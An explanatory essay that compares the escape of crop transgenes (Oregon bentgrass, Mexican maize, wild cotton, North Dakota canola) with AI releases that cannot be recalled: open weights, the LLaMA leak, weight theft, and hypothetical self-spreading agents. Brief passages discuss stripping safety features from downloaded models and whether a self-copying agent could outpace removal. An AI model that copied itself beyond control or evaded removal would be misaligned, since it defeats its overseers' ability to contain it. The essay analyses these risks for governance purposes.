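# What transgene escape teaches about AI releases that cannot be recalled

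## What is transgene escape, and which AI releases resemble it?

A transgene is a gene that scientists have put into an organism by genetic engineering, often from another species. Transgene escape happens when that gene, or a plant carrying it, ends up outside the area where its developer or a regulator meant it to stay. This can happen when bees carry pollen from an engineered crop to a neighbour's field, seed falls off a lorry, or a worker puts trial seed in the wrong bin. Farmers have grown engineered crops commercially since the mid-1990s, and biologists, courts and regulators have since built up a long record of escapes and their consequences.

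Some AI releases are like these crops in that the developer cannot take them back. Once a company posts a model's files for download, strangers hold copies on machines the company will never see. An AI agent that copied itself from computer to computer would pose the same problem without anyone choosing to download it. The crop record is worth consulting because it is older and much larger than the record on AI, but whether it applies depends on what escapes in each case.

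### Engineered crops and how they reach the field

Farmers planted 216 million hectares of genetically modified (GM) crops worldwide in 2025, an area about the size of Greenland, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Nearly all of that land is planted with crops that have herbicide tolerance, insect resistance, or both. Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a whole field with a weedkiller such as glyphosate without killing the crop. Insect resistance usually comes from genes of a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which let the plant make a protein that poisons certain insects. In the United States, herbicide-tolerant seed covered 96 percent of soybean land in 2025, and seed with both traits covered 84 percent of maize land, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops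 in the United States*.

Biologists have engineered many other traits, including longer shelf life, more vitamins and resistance to disease. The National Academies (2016), which advise the US government on science, give a mix of scientific, economic, social and regulatory reasons why most such traits are not in commercial production. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* summarises a 2022 industry survey that put the average time to bring a new trait to market at 16.5 years, up from 13.1 a decade before. AgroPages explained that the data came from four very large developers (BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta) and covered only big commodity crops, so they are a poor guide to what a university would need. Still, a company that must wait that long and spend more than $100 million wants a trait, such as weed or pest control, that sells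 on tens of millions of hectares every season.

This limits what we can learn from the escape record. The record largely covers two traits, and one of them helps a plant only where someone sprays herbicide.

To develop a genetically modified crop, technicians insert a gene into plant cells and grow whole plants from the altered cells. The gene usually lands at a different spot in the genome each time, and biologists call each insertion in a plant line an event. Regulators approve each event separately, and laboratories can test for individual events. The developer discards most events, grows the promising ones in a greenhouse and then in field trials, and submits a file to the authorities. *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties* (Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks, 2026) lists what assessors look at: the inserted DNA, a comparison with the ordinary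 crop, the safety of food and feed, the effects on the environment, and a plan for monitoring. The environmental part covers crossing with wild plants or conventional crops.

Until approval, the developer has to rely on containment, meaning physical, procedural or biological measures that keep an organism within set limits. Examples are greenhouse walls, a minimum distance to the next field, and plant sterility. The term also applies to AI systems, where the measures are access controls and isolated computers.

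Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* points out that the same genetic edit can trigger years of environmental assessment in one country and not in another. Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* describes one of the stricter systems, Australia's, where the Gene Technology Act 2000 prohibits any dealing with a modified organism outside four permitted streams, with licences for work inside a containment facility and for release into the environment. The regulator does not weigh economic benefit at any stage of the risk analysis. The regime is precautionary, meaning that it restricts a release until someone has shown that the release is safe. The drafters evidently expected some accidents, because the Act also offers a licence of up to twelve months to people who come into possession of a modified organism by accident.

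### What gets out, and what then becomes of it

Gene flow is the movement of genes between populations by pollen, seed or plant fragments, and it is far older than genetic engineering. Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks describe how sugar beet crossed with wild sea beet in Europe and produced a persistent weed that cut sugar yields. They also report the European Food Safety Authority's position that gene flow is not a hazard in itself, so assessors have to examine its consequences.

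A transgene often fails to become established in a wild or conventional population. Pollen has to reach a compatible plant that is flowering at the same time. The hybrid seed has to germinate, and the hybrid has to survive and be fertile. Its offspring then have to cross back into the population, generation after generation, until the gene has a lasting place there, a stage biologists call introgression. This can happen even when crossing is rare. In one model that Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks review, a transgene had a high chance of spreading to every plant in a network of wild populations even when both crossing and selection were weak. The model covered a simple case, an annual species that mated at random and left no dormant seed in the soil.

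Whole crop plants can also escape and form feral populations, which live and reproduce outside cultivation, for instance on road verges or railway embankments. Whether a feral population lasts depends on its growth factor, the average number of successors that each plant leaves per generation. After ten generations, a population of 1,000 plants shrinks to about one if its growth factor is 0.5 and grows to nearly 58,000 if it is 1.5. If seed from lorries also adds 100 plants in every generation, a population with a growth factor of *R* = 0.5 settles at 100 / (1 − *R*) = 200 plants and stays there as long as the lorries keep coming. A surveyor who returned each year would find a stable population, even though it could not sustain itself without the new seed.

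Regulators and courts use "unauthorised presence" for GM material found where no approval covers it, and "adventitious presence" more broadly for the unintended spread of GM seed, including seed of approved events. People commonly call both "contamination". Robaey (2016), in *Gone with the Wind*, considers that word misleading because it comes from food safety, where it suggests toxins or bacteria. In the European Union, a conventional product needs no GM label if traces of approved GM material stay below 0.9 percent and the producer could not reasonably have avoided them.

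### Weights and agents

The part of an AI model that can escape is its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. In a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send in requests. In an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers don't release the training code and data.

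A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, limit or revoke access, repair safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can then fine-tune the model (train it further for a new purpose), remove its safety features and pass on the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

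A self-spreading agent is an AI system that copies itself to other machines without a person directing each copy. It needs its own weights or access to a model hosted elsewhere, as well as computers to run on and a way to get into them. Growth factor applies here too, but it counts copies instead of plants. Whether an agent could keep its growth factor above one while people tried to remove it is an empirical question.

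### Three things "irreversible" can mean

Writers on open weights often call a release irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the phrase "irreversibility dilemma". The word "irreversible" conflates three claims, some of which can be true when others are false: that nobody can collect the copies, that nobody can eradicate the descendants, and that nobody can undo the consequences.

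Since the 1990s, florists have sold violet carnations that get their colour from other flowers' genes. Only the copies of those genes in bouquets already sold were beyond recall, because a cut stem leaves no offspring, and the bouquets themselves were gone within a few weeks.

Suppose a seed company buys back every bag of a herbicide-tolerant crop and ploughs up every field, but pollen has already carried the gene for tolerance into a wild relative. The gene lives on in plants the company never sold. In a meadow that nobody sprays, it may give those plants no advantage and do no visible harm, in which case the only irreversible effect is that their descendants carry it.

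A closed AI model can be an example of the opposite case, in which the release can be recalled but the harm can't be undone. U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote in June 2023 that criminals had used ChatGPT for phishing and financial fraud. Because OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights to itself, it could switch off the model the same day and leave no copy or descendant running anywhere, but that wouldn't return the victims' money.

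For the purpose of comparing crops with AI, a release is irreversible if the releaser cannot feasibly remove all copies or descendants. The definition leaves out harm because a gene or model that cannot be recalled may do no damage, while a system that its owner can shut down in a minute may do a great deal. The AI literature mostly focuses on copies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) bases its claim of irreversibility on the lack of any way to roll back all existing copies.

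### Four ways out

Crops leave their developers' control by four main routes, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Route | Crop | AI counterpart | Did the developer choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sale | Farmers buy and plant seed of an approved event | Open-weight publication: the developer posts the weights for download | Yes |
| Escape from a trial | Pollen or seed leaves a test plot or a seed store | Leak: weights get beyond a restricted circle of users or staff | No, but it chose to run the trial or share the weights |
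| Smuggling or theft | Someone takes seed across a border or out of a store without permission | Theft: an intruder copies weights from the developer's systems | No |
| Self-propagation | Feral plants and hybrids reproduce unaided | Self-spreading agent: the system copies itself to new machines | Usually not |

The AI evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Developers routinely publish open weights, but at the end of 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft, although they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. One route can also lead to another. Seed from an approved sale can go feral, and a downloaded model can end up inside an agent that copies itself.

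Meta's LLaMA is a well-documented example of a leak. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced this family of language models and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. The files were shared as a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central copy to delete. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

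Meta did not deny the leak, and it stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also appeared to be filing takedown requests. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received one on copyright grounds, and the repository went offline. Casual users may give up when the obvious download page disappears, but takedowns don't remove copies on private disks. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley concluded that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". Their letter also discusses Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. The researchers took Alpaca down shortly after release because of its false and troubling answers, but the LLaMA weights stayed in circulation. The only actual misuse the senators cited was automated profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder. The other misuse they described was plausible but hypothetical.

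The release of LLaMA resembles a field trial that went wrong, because Meta limited it to vetted people on conditions that did not hold. The comparison is imperfect, since wind and insects carry pollen out of a test plot, whereas a person chose to upload the weights. That makes the case close to smuggling. The senators thought it was close to publication, arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread widely with so few protections in place.

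### A comparison with a history

People have compared AI and genetic engineering for decades. In *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Genetic Engineering*, Dickson (1984) looked to the young biotechnology industry for lessons on how an academic subject becomes a business. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, later took up his parallels. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens by describing a promising and feared technology in terms that fit both. Yusoff compares Australia's gene technology law with the European Union's AI Act and prefers the Australian law as a model for regulating AI in health care.

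Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise AI initiatives modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, an invitation-only meeting at which scientists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. They argue that these initiatives copied the faults of a model in which experts write the rules for their own field. Their warning applies to any borrowing from biotechnology, since a familiar precedent may not have worked well.

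These comparisons deal mainly with markets, laws and public fears. A narrower comparison covers what happens after a crop gene or an AI model gets out. It is best treated as a hypothesis that things which multiply outside their developer's control behave alike enough for the history of one to inform decisions about the other. This hypothesis can be tested. It predicts that copies of a model will spread or fade according to the advantage they give, as genes do, that containment will sometimes fail even under strict rules, and that some of the harm will fall on people who had no say in the release.

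There are good reasons to doubt the comparison between escaped transgenes and released model weights. A weight file does not grow or mate, so it spreads only when someone copies it. The copy is exact and takes hours, while a crop takes a season. Models also go out of date quickly, so people may stop using the weights while every copy still exists, which has no close parallel in a weed. A farmer who finds a neighbour's transgene in the harvest often did not want it and may help to remove it. People who downloaded LLaMA from a torrent went looking for it, so a recall would get much less cooperation from them.

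## How do transgenes leave the field, and how far do they travel?

To learn anything about copied models from crop genes, we need to know how the genes escaped and whether the ones that spread were the ones that helped the plants carrying them. An inserted gene is a good tracer because a laboratory can distinguish it from what grew in the landscape before. Biologists have tracked such genes over distances from a few metres to 21 kilometres, and grain ships have carried them much further.

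### Routes out of a field

Pollen travels on the wind or on insects and must arrive alive to fertilise another plant. Plants that mostly fertilise themselves, such as rice and wheat, seldom pass genes to their neighbours through pollen, while many grasses depend on pollen from other plants. Loureiro, Escorial and Chueca (2016), in *Pollen-Mediated Movement of Herbicide Resistance Genes in Lolium rigidum*, measured how quickly crossing declines with distance in annual ryegrass. They tracked a herbicide resistance gene that was not a transgene, but pollen carries transgenes in the same way. Next to the source, resistant pollen had fathered between 5.5 and 11.6 percent of the seedlings. At 25 metres downwind, it had fathered at most 4.1 percent.

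Seed can travel further than pollen and survive longer. The pollen of creeping bentgrass, a fine-leaved grass used on golf greens, dies within about three hours. Seed heads that fall into an irrigation canal drift at about 19 metres a minute, and the seeds can still germinate after 17 weeks in water. Deer, cattle and geese also carry the seeds, which can lie dormant in soil for at least four years. These figures come from the *Preliminary Plant Pest Risk Assessment* (2015) of an engineered bentgrass by the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The plant also spreads by surface stems called stolons, and a broken piece of stolon can take root wherever water or a vehicle drops it.

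Harvesters always leave some seed behind. Plants that grow from this seed the next year, called volunteers, can flower among a different crop or a conventional variety of the same one. Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks list several crop traits that make volunteers less likely, including seed that does not lie dormant and pods that hold their seed until harvest.

Grain sold for food or animal feed is usually alive. Snow (2009) points out in *Unwanted Transgenes Re-Discovered in Oaxacan Maize* that engineered maize is shipped all over the world and can germinate, grow and cross with local varieties when it arrives. Canola seed spilled from lorries and trains has started roadside populations.

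People also move seed on purpose without knowing that it contains transgenes. Many small farmers save part of their harvest for sowing, swap seed with relatives or buy it at a market. A sack of seed can carry a transgene to the next valley in an afternoon, which pollen would be very unlikely to do.

Finally, seed stocks get mixed up. Trial seed and commercial seed may pass through the same drills, harvesters and stores, and seed of two maize varieties looks much the same. Cleaning helps a great deal when the seeds differ. After engineered bentgrass got into Kentucky bluegrass fields in Oregon, inspectors quarantined the seed from those fields for four years and tested 102 lots. They found no engineered seed, according to APHIS, which took the figures from the companies' own petition. Bentgrass ripens later than bluegrass and its seed is less than a third of the size, so most of the bentgrass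 seed that gets into the harvest drops out in the cleaning machines.

### The Oregon bentgrass

The Scotts Company and Monsanto developed a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass for golf courses. In 2002, before any approval, growers planted 162 hectares of it near Madras in central Oregon. The fields lay inside a control area of about 4,500 hectares, where the state set isolation distances and other rules for growing seed.

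The fields flowered and set seed in 2003. That summer, strong winds blew seed heads off the fields, where they had been cut and left in rows to dry. Scotts removed the crop after harvest and began finding and removing the escaped plants. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2007) later called the release accidental. Its inspectors alleged that Scotts had not run the trial in a way that kept the grass and its offspring from persisting.

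Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, measured how far pollen carried a glyphosate-resistance gene from fields of the engineered grass. They placed "sentinel" plants without the gene around the area and also studied bentgrasses and related species that already grew there. They collected seed from both groups, grew it in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate, and tested the survivors for the engineered protein and the gene. Seed from 75 of 138 sentinels and 29 of 69 resident plants produced resistant seedlings. The furthest of these sentinels was 21 kilometres from the fields and the furthest resident plant was 14 kilometres away, though most of the crossing happened within 2 kilometres downwind.

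The pollen lives for three hours at most, so a grain that was still alive after travelling 21 kilometres must have averaged at least 7 kilometres an hour. *Long-distance GM pollen movement of creeping bentgrass using modeled wind trajectory analysis* (2007) uses an atmospheric model to trace the winds 10 and 100 metres above the fields.

Pollen had not been found to travel so far in earlier trials. In experiments with small groups of plants, which APHIS reviewed, viable pollen got no further than about 350 metres. A New Jersey trial with five pollen donors produced no hybrids with redtop, a related grass, among nearly 2.3 million seedlings. Around Madras, the Watrud team found that 0.04 percent of 397,000 redtop seedlings were hybrids, or roughly 160 plants. The Oregon fields were far larger than an experimental plot, and a large field sheds so much pollen that even very unlikely crossings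 happen somewhere. Predictions based on the small trials would have badly underestimated the spread.

### Few crossings, many resistant plants

From 2003 to 2006, a team from Oregon State University surveyed 610 kilometres of canals, ditches, roadsides and pipelines in and around the control area. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, describe tests on seed that the team collected from plants without the gene. The researchers sprayed the seedlings twice with glyphosate over five weeks, then tested the survivors for the protein and the gene. Because the mother plants lacked the gene, any resistant seedling must have got it from pollen.

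| Year | Resistant seedlings from creeping bentgrass | Resistant seedlings from redtop |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 29 of 1,063 (2.73%) | 29 of 14,351 (0.20%) |
| 2004 | 9 of 719 (1.25%) | 51 of 138,960 (0.04%) |
| 2005 | 16 of 6,394 (0.25%) | 0 of 21,585 |
| 2006 | 0 of 3,494 | 2 of 51,277 (0.004%) |

We would expect the fall after 2003, once the fields had gone. It is only a rough guide, because the team did not search the same area each year and the 2003 figure for creeping bentgrass comes from the seed of only four mother plants. That figure is far above the 0.03 percent that Watrud's group found among resident creeping bentgrass in the same year. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith suggest that distance explains the gap, since Watrud's group looked only outside the control area.

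The same survey also covered established plants, where the results were quite different. *Gene Escape from Glyphosate-Resistant Creeping Bentgrass Fields* (Zapiola, Mallory-Smith and colleagues, 2006) reports that more than half of the 900-odd creeping bentgrass plants tested in 2005 were resistant, as were 62 percent of the 585 tested in 2006.

Seed explains much of why 62 percent of the plants were resistant even though pollen was passing the gene to hardly any seedlings. The wind had scattered ripe engineered seed in 2003, and the plants that grew from it bred largely true, with between 90 and 99 percent of the seedlings from resistant plants also resistant. Bentgrass is also perennial, so a plant that establishes itself in a ditch can drop seed for years.

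The rest of the explanation is that growers and irrigation district staff sprayed glyphosate along the waterways, which killed ordinary bentgrass and spared the engineered kind. Suppose a ditch holds 100 plants, of which 20 are resistant, and spraying kills 64 of the other 80. The ditch now has 36 plants, and 56 percent of them are resistant, even though no new resistant plants have grown. The 62 percent is therefore evidence that resistant plants did better than ordinary ones, but not that their number was rising.

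The gene also crossed into other species. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith confirmed 82 engineered seedlings whose mothers were redtop. They established parentage by comparing two kinds of DNA. In these grasses, DNA in the chloroplasts (the green bodies in plant cells) comes from the mother, while DNA in the nucleus comes from both parents. A seedling with redtop chloroplasts and the engineered gene must therefore have had a redtop mother and an engineered father. In two of the seedlings, they also identified DNA from both species in the nucleus. The hybrid seedlings were vigorous and long-lived, but they grew in a greenhouse. The one bentgrass-redtop hybrid that the team confirmed growing wild did not carry the transgene, but it shows that such crosses can establish themselves outdoors.

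One seedling, from 2005, was a cross between the engineered bentgrass and rabbitfoot grass, which belongs to a different genus. The rabbitfoot grass supplied the pollen. Breeders have proposed making engineered plants male-sterile, meaning they shed no working pollen, but that would not have prevented this cross.

### Maize in Mexico

Researchers in Oregon knew where the gene came from and when it escaped, but those in Mexico had to work backwards from the plants. For years they disagreed about whether the plants contained transgenes at all.

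People first domesticated maize in Mexico, and small farmers there still grow landraces, local varieties that they maintain by saving seed. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, of the University of California, Berkeley, reported engineered DNA in landraces from the mountains of Oaxaca, although Mexico had halted the planting of GM maize in 1998. They used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Four of six ears tested positive, according to *Transgenes in Mexican maize* (Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2009). Quist and Chapela also claimed that the foreign DNA had landed in many different places in the genome. Critics replied that the method behind this claim easily produces false results, and in 2002 the journal *Nature* said that the evidence had not justified publishing the paper. The criticism of the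 first claim, that transgenes were present at all, was much weaker.

A team led by Sol Ortiz-García then tested more than 150,000 seeds from 125 fields in Oaxaca in 2003 and 2004, and in 2005 reported no transgenes. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues later found transgenes in 3 of 23 localities sampled in 2001. Samples from nine localities in 2002 tested negative, but the team found transgenes again in 2004 when they returned to two of the original three.

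In *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico*, Dyer and colleagues (2009) tested seed that farmers across the country had supplied in 2002. They looked for two engineered proteins, one that gives tolerance to glyphosate and one that kills insects. About 5 percent of seed lots tested positive, with 6 lots positive for the glyphosate-tolerance protein and 10 for the insect-killing one. The positive lots clustered in the southeast, especially in Oaxaca and Veracruz.

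Clustering largely explains why careful teams got opposite answers. Suppose that 3 of 23 villages have the gene and a team picks 9 villages at random. The chance that it misses all three is (14 × 13 × 12) / (23 × 22 × 21), or about 21 percent, and testing more ears in the 9 villages would not lower that chance. A large number of seeds can also be misleading, because all the kernels on an ear share one mother. A thousand kernels from ten ears represent only ten mother plants.

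The way farmers handle seed keeps transgenes in clusters. In *New Genes in Traditional Seed Systems*, van Heerwaarden, Ortega Del Vecchyo and colleagues (2012) modeled landraces as many small populations that farmers link by exchanging seed. In the model, seed exchange carried transgenes much further than pollen alone. But farmers who changed seed mostly replaced their old stock instead of mixing the two, so the gene was easy to miss even though it had spread widely, because it stayed common in a few places and absent from most.

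Laboratory methods added to the confusion. A protein test misses a gene that is present but inactive, while PCR is sensitive enough to detect trace contamination from another sample. Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017), in *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, attribute the mixed results partly to the lack of a common method for testing landraces.

Together, the surveys are strong evidence that some Mexican landraces carried transgenes in the early 2000s. The 2005 study is still evidence that the genes were not common across the fields it sampled. None of these early surveys could establish whether the gene had persisted in a village or kept arriving in new seed.

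*Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use* (2023) surveyed 906 small producers in Mexico City, Oaxaca and Chiapas and compared their answers with tests of their maize to find out which farmers are most exposed to transgenes. In Oaxaca, transgenes were more common among farmers who sold seed, and most common in regions where earlier studies had reported them. In Chiapas, the highest shares of positive samples came from areas bordering Guatemala and from a region where growers multiply improved seed. These patterns fit the idea that people carry transgenes from place to place. Some of the other associations look more like chance, because the analysis searched through many variables and there is no obvious reason for some results, such as a higher risk among Oaxacan farmers aged 43 to 46.

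### Wild cotton and its ants

Most studies of transgene escape only detect the gene. Research on Mexico's wild cotton has also examined how the gene affects the plants that acquire it.

Growers in northern Mexico have planted GM cotton since 1996. Wild cotton also grows in Mexico, in scattered patches that die out and come back, and populations on the Pacific side have contained an insect-resistance gene since at least 2003, according to *Residual Effects of Transgenic Cotton on the Intestinal Microbiota of Dysdercus concinnus* (2023).

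Wild cotton secretes nectar outside its flowers, and some of the ants that come for it drive off plant-eating insects. *Ongoing ecological and evolutionary consequences by the presence of transgenes* (2021) compared wild cotton plants with no transgene, an insect-resistance gene or a glyphosate-tolerance gene. The researchers treated some of the plants with methyl jasmonate, a substance that plants release when they are eaten and that normally stimulates nectar production.

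Plants with the insect-resistance gene made a lot of nectar whether or not they received the treatment. An aggressive ant species dominated on them, and they suffered the least damage. Plants with the herbicide gene made very little nectar, attracted an ant that does not defend its host, and suffered the most damage. A developer would not have predicted either result from the gene's purpose, and the herbicide gene's effect was a disadvantage in a place where nobody sprays.

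The comparison involved only 21 plants, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The effects could also come from other crop genes, which a wild plant may have inherited from its cultivated ancestor along with the transgene. Centuries of breeding could have changed how cotton makes nectar, in which case the transgene would only be a marker of crop ancestry. Either way, crossing with the crop had changed how wild plants interacted with insects.

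### The arithmetic of repeated arrival

A gene can become common without being useful if enough copies keep arriving. Population geneticists describe this with two quantities. The inflow *m* is the share of a population's gene copies that newcomers replace each generation, and the disadvantage *s* is the fraction by which the gene reduces its carriers' reproductive success.

Take a wild population next to a crop in which every plant carries the transgene, and let *m* be 1 percent. If the gene has no effect on survival or reproduction, then 99 percent of the original gene copies remain after one generation, 99 percent of those after two, and so on. After *t* generations the transgene's frequency is

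1 − (1 − *m*)^*t*

which comes to 39.5 percent after 50 generations. With enough time it approaches 100 percent. An inflow of 1 percent is not especially high. A seedling gets only half its genes from pollen, so it would take crop pollen fathering 2 percent of the seeds, and the first-year figure near the Oregon fields was higher than that.

If the gene is costly, selection works against the inflow. Let *p* be the gene's current frequency. Selection first reduces it to *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sp*), and then the newcomers arrive. The two effects cancel out when

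*p* = *m* / *s*

provided that *s* is larger than *m*. With an inflow of 1 percent and a cost of 10 percent, the gene settles at 10 percent of the population. With a cost of 2 percent it settles at 50 percent. If the cost is smaller than the inflow, there is no such balance and the transgene eventually takes over, even though it harms its carriers.

These cases diverge once the farmer stops planting the crop. The gene with a 10 percent disadvantage falls from a frequency of 10 percent to about 1.3 percent within 20 generations. The neutral gene stays at roughly the same frequency, changing only by chance. A gene with a 10 percent advantage would spread without further planting, rising from 1 percent to 54 percent in 50 generations.

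These formulas assume a large, freely mixing population and a constant inflow. Mexican maize and wild cotton fit neither assumption well, since both live in small, patchy populations where chance can remove a gene or make it common. The formulas still help in interpreting a survey. A transgene found at 10 percent might be one that harms the plant and persists only because new copies keep arriving, or one that helps the plant and is spreading, and a single count isn't enough to distinguish them. The same problem arose with the roadside plants that lorries kept replenishing, and it would arise for anyone who counted the copies of an AI model in use without knowing how many were new downloads.

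### Is escape rare, and does it matter?

Many biologists and regulators think the danger has been exaggerated. They argue that most transgenes never become established in wild plants, and that those that do are mostly harmless.

Part of their case rests on the long record of crossing between crops and wild plants. Norman Ellstrand, a plant geneticist at the University of California, Riverside, has spent much of his career documenting it. In a 1999 review, he and two colleagues found that 12 of the world's 13 most important food crops cross with wild relatives somewhere. APHIS cites the review as evidence that gene flow made wild relatives of rice, sorghum, sunflower and a few other crops weedier. Those cases came from conventional breeding. This evidence suggests that the risk depends on the trait rather than on whether the gene was engineered. It is weaker support for the idea that harm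 is rare, because a handful of bad cases is a substantial share of the major crops.

The 2026 review by Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks supports the sceptics on several points, but it gives little support to the view that escape is rare. Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks hold that a transferred gene must give an advantage before it can affect the environment significantly. They report that potato, maize, tomato and wheat have little potential to cross with wild plants outside the regions where those crops originated or are most diverse. But they describe transgene escape into conventional crops and wild relatives as extensive, and they say that in canola it can make feral or related plants weedier.

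Some of the disagreement is about whether to count the rate of gene flow or the number of plants that carry the gene. Watrud's group tested 565,000 seedlings of resident creeping bentgrass and found the gene in about three of every ten thousand, a low rate that still amounts to about 170 seedlings. Bauer-Panskus and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the bentgrass had escaped control in both space and time. They also judged gene flow from engineered cotton into natural populations highly likely.

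The case against serious harm is stronger. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency who found the bentgrass growing wild told The New York Times that it would probably not pose an ecological threat. APHIS reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 90 experiments at 65 locations, in which the engineered grass grew, competed and set seed much like ordinary varieties. Scotts and Monsanto supplied most of those data, and most of the experiments took place on managed land, so they are weaker evidence of how the grass behaves on a riverbank. But Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, who had no product to defend, also write that the gene gives the plant neither an advantage nor a disadvantage where nobody uses glyphosate.

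Along the canals of central Oregon, glyphosate is the most common herbicide near water because it works well and breaks down quickly. The two herbicides that APHIS found most widely used against the resistant grass are not approved for canals with water in them, so crews have to wait until a canal is dry or nearly dry, and by then the grass has often gone to seed.

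## Can an escaped transgene be recalled?

Whether an escaped transgene can be recalled depends largely on whether the escaped plants can keep up their numbers without human help. Crews have been removing engineered bentgrass from central Oregon since 2003, and it was still growing there in 2018. By contrast, an engineered rice that inspectors found in 28 countries in 2006 had almost disappeared from their reports by 2009. This difference matters for the comparison with AI, which rests on the idea that some releases cannot be undone.

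### Stopping the supply

A short formula separates escapes that fade by themselves from escapes that last:

next year's plants = *R* × this year's plants + *A*

*R* is the growth factor and *A* is the number of plants that arrive each year from outside. If *R* is 0.5 and leaking lorries add 100 plants a year to a roadside population, it stays at 200 only as long as the leaks continue. Once they stop, the population falls to 100 plants in the first year, 50 in the second and less than one in the eighth, even if nobody pulls any up.

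With *R* above one, cutting off the arrivals is not enough, because the plants multiply without them. Someone has to kill plants before they set seed, and has to do it every year. If crews kill a share *k* of the plants in time, the growth factor drops to *R*(1 − *k*), which is below one only when

*k* > 1 − 1 / *R*

That means more than a third of the plants each year for a growth factor of 1.5, and more than two thirds for a growth factor of 3. Killing a larger share also shortens the job. At a growth factor of 1.5, crews that kill nine plants in ten each year clear a population of 1,000 in four years, while crews that kill only half need about 25.

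Buried seed slows the decline of an escaped population. *A Review of the Unintentional Release of Feral Genetically Modified Rapeseed* (Sohn, Pandian and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that canola seed can survive in the ground for 4 to 15 years. It also describes canola in California that came up at thousands of plants per hectare four years after a harvest, although no plant had added seed in between. In the formula, buried seed keeps adding plants after lorries stop spilling seed. Suppose the soil supplies 50 plants in the first year after the lorries stop, 25 in the second, and half as many each year after that. The population of 200 then takes eleven years to fall below one plant, instead of eight.

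### Canola on North Dakota's roads

North Dakota grows most of the canola in the United States, and farmers there plant almost only types engineered to tolerate one of two weedkillers, glyphosate or glufosinate. Schafer, Ross and colleagues surveyed the state's roadsides for escaped plants in 2010 and reported the survey in *The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S.* (2011). *Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.* (Travers, Bishop and Sagers, 2024) describes a repeat of the survey in 2021.

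Both times, crews drove the main east-west roads before the crop in the fields flowered. They stopped every 8 kilometres, counted the canola along 50 metres of verge, and picked one plant at random wherever they found any. They tested its leaves with strips that detect the proteins that cause the two kinds of herbicide tolerance.

| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites surveyed | 634 | 623 |
| Sites with canola | 45% | 42% |
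| Plants counted | 18,960 | 9,884 |
| Tested plants with glyphosate tolerance only | 41% | 8% |
| Tested plants with glufosinate tolerance only | 39% | 67% |
| Tested plants with both | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Tested plants with neither | 20% | 24% |

Travers and colleagues give a second pair of figures for glyphosate tolerance, 51 percent in 2010 and 10 percent in 2021, which also show a steep drop. The 51 percent is the share among plants that had a transgene. In the data table from Schafer and colleagues, 117 plants had glyphosate tolerance alone, which is 51 percent of the 231 transgenic plants but 41 percent of all 288 tested. The 10 percent is close to the share among transgenic plants in 2021, and the four shares for that year add up to about 100 percent only with the lower of the paper's two figures.

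A population that depends entirely on spilled seed should grow when farmers plant more of the crop. The area planted with canola rose by about 26 percent between the surveys, yet the crews counted roughly half as many plants in the second. Travers and colleagues suggest that drought explains the drop, since Minot, in the centre of the state, had 38 percent less rain than usual from May to August 2021. That is plausible, but two counts eleven years apart can't show whether the cause was one bad summer or a long decline. The share of sites with canola barely changed, and chance alone could explain that small change.

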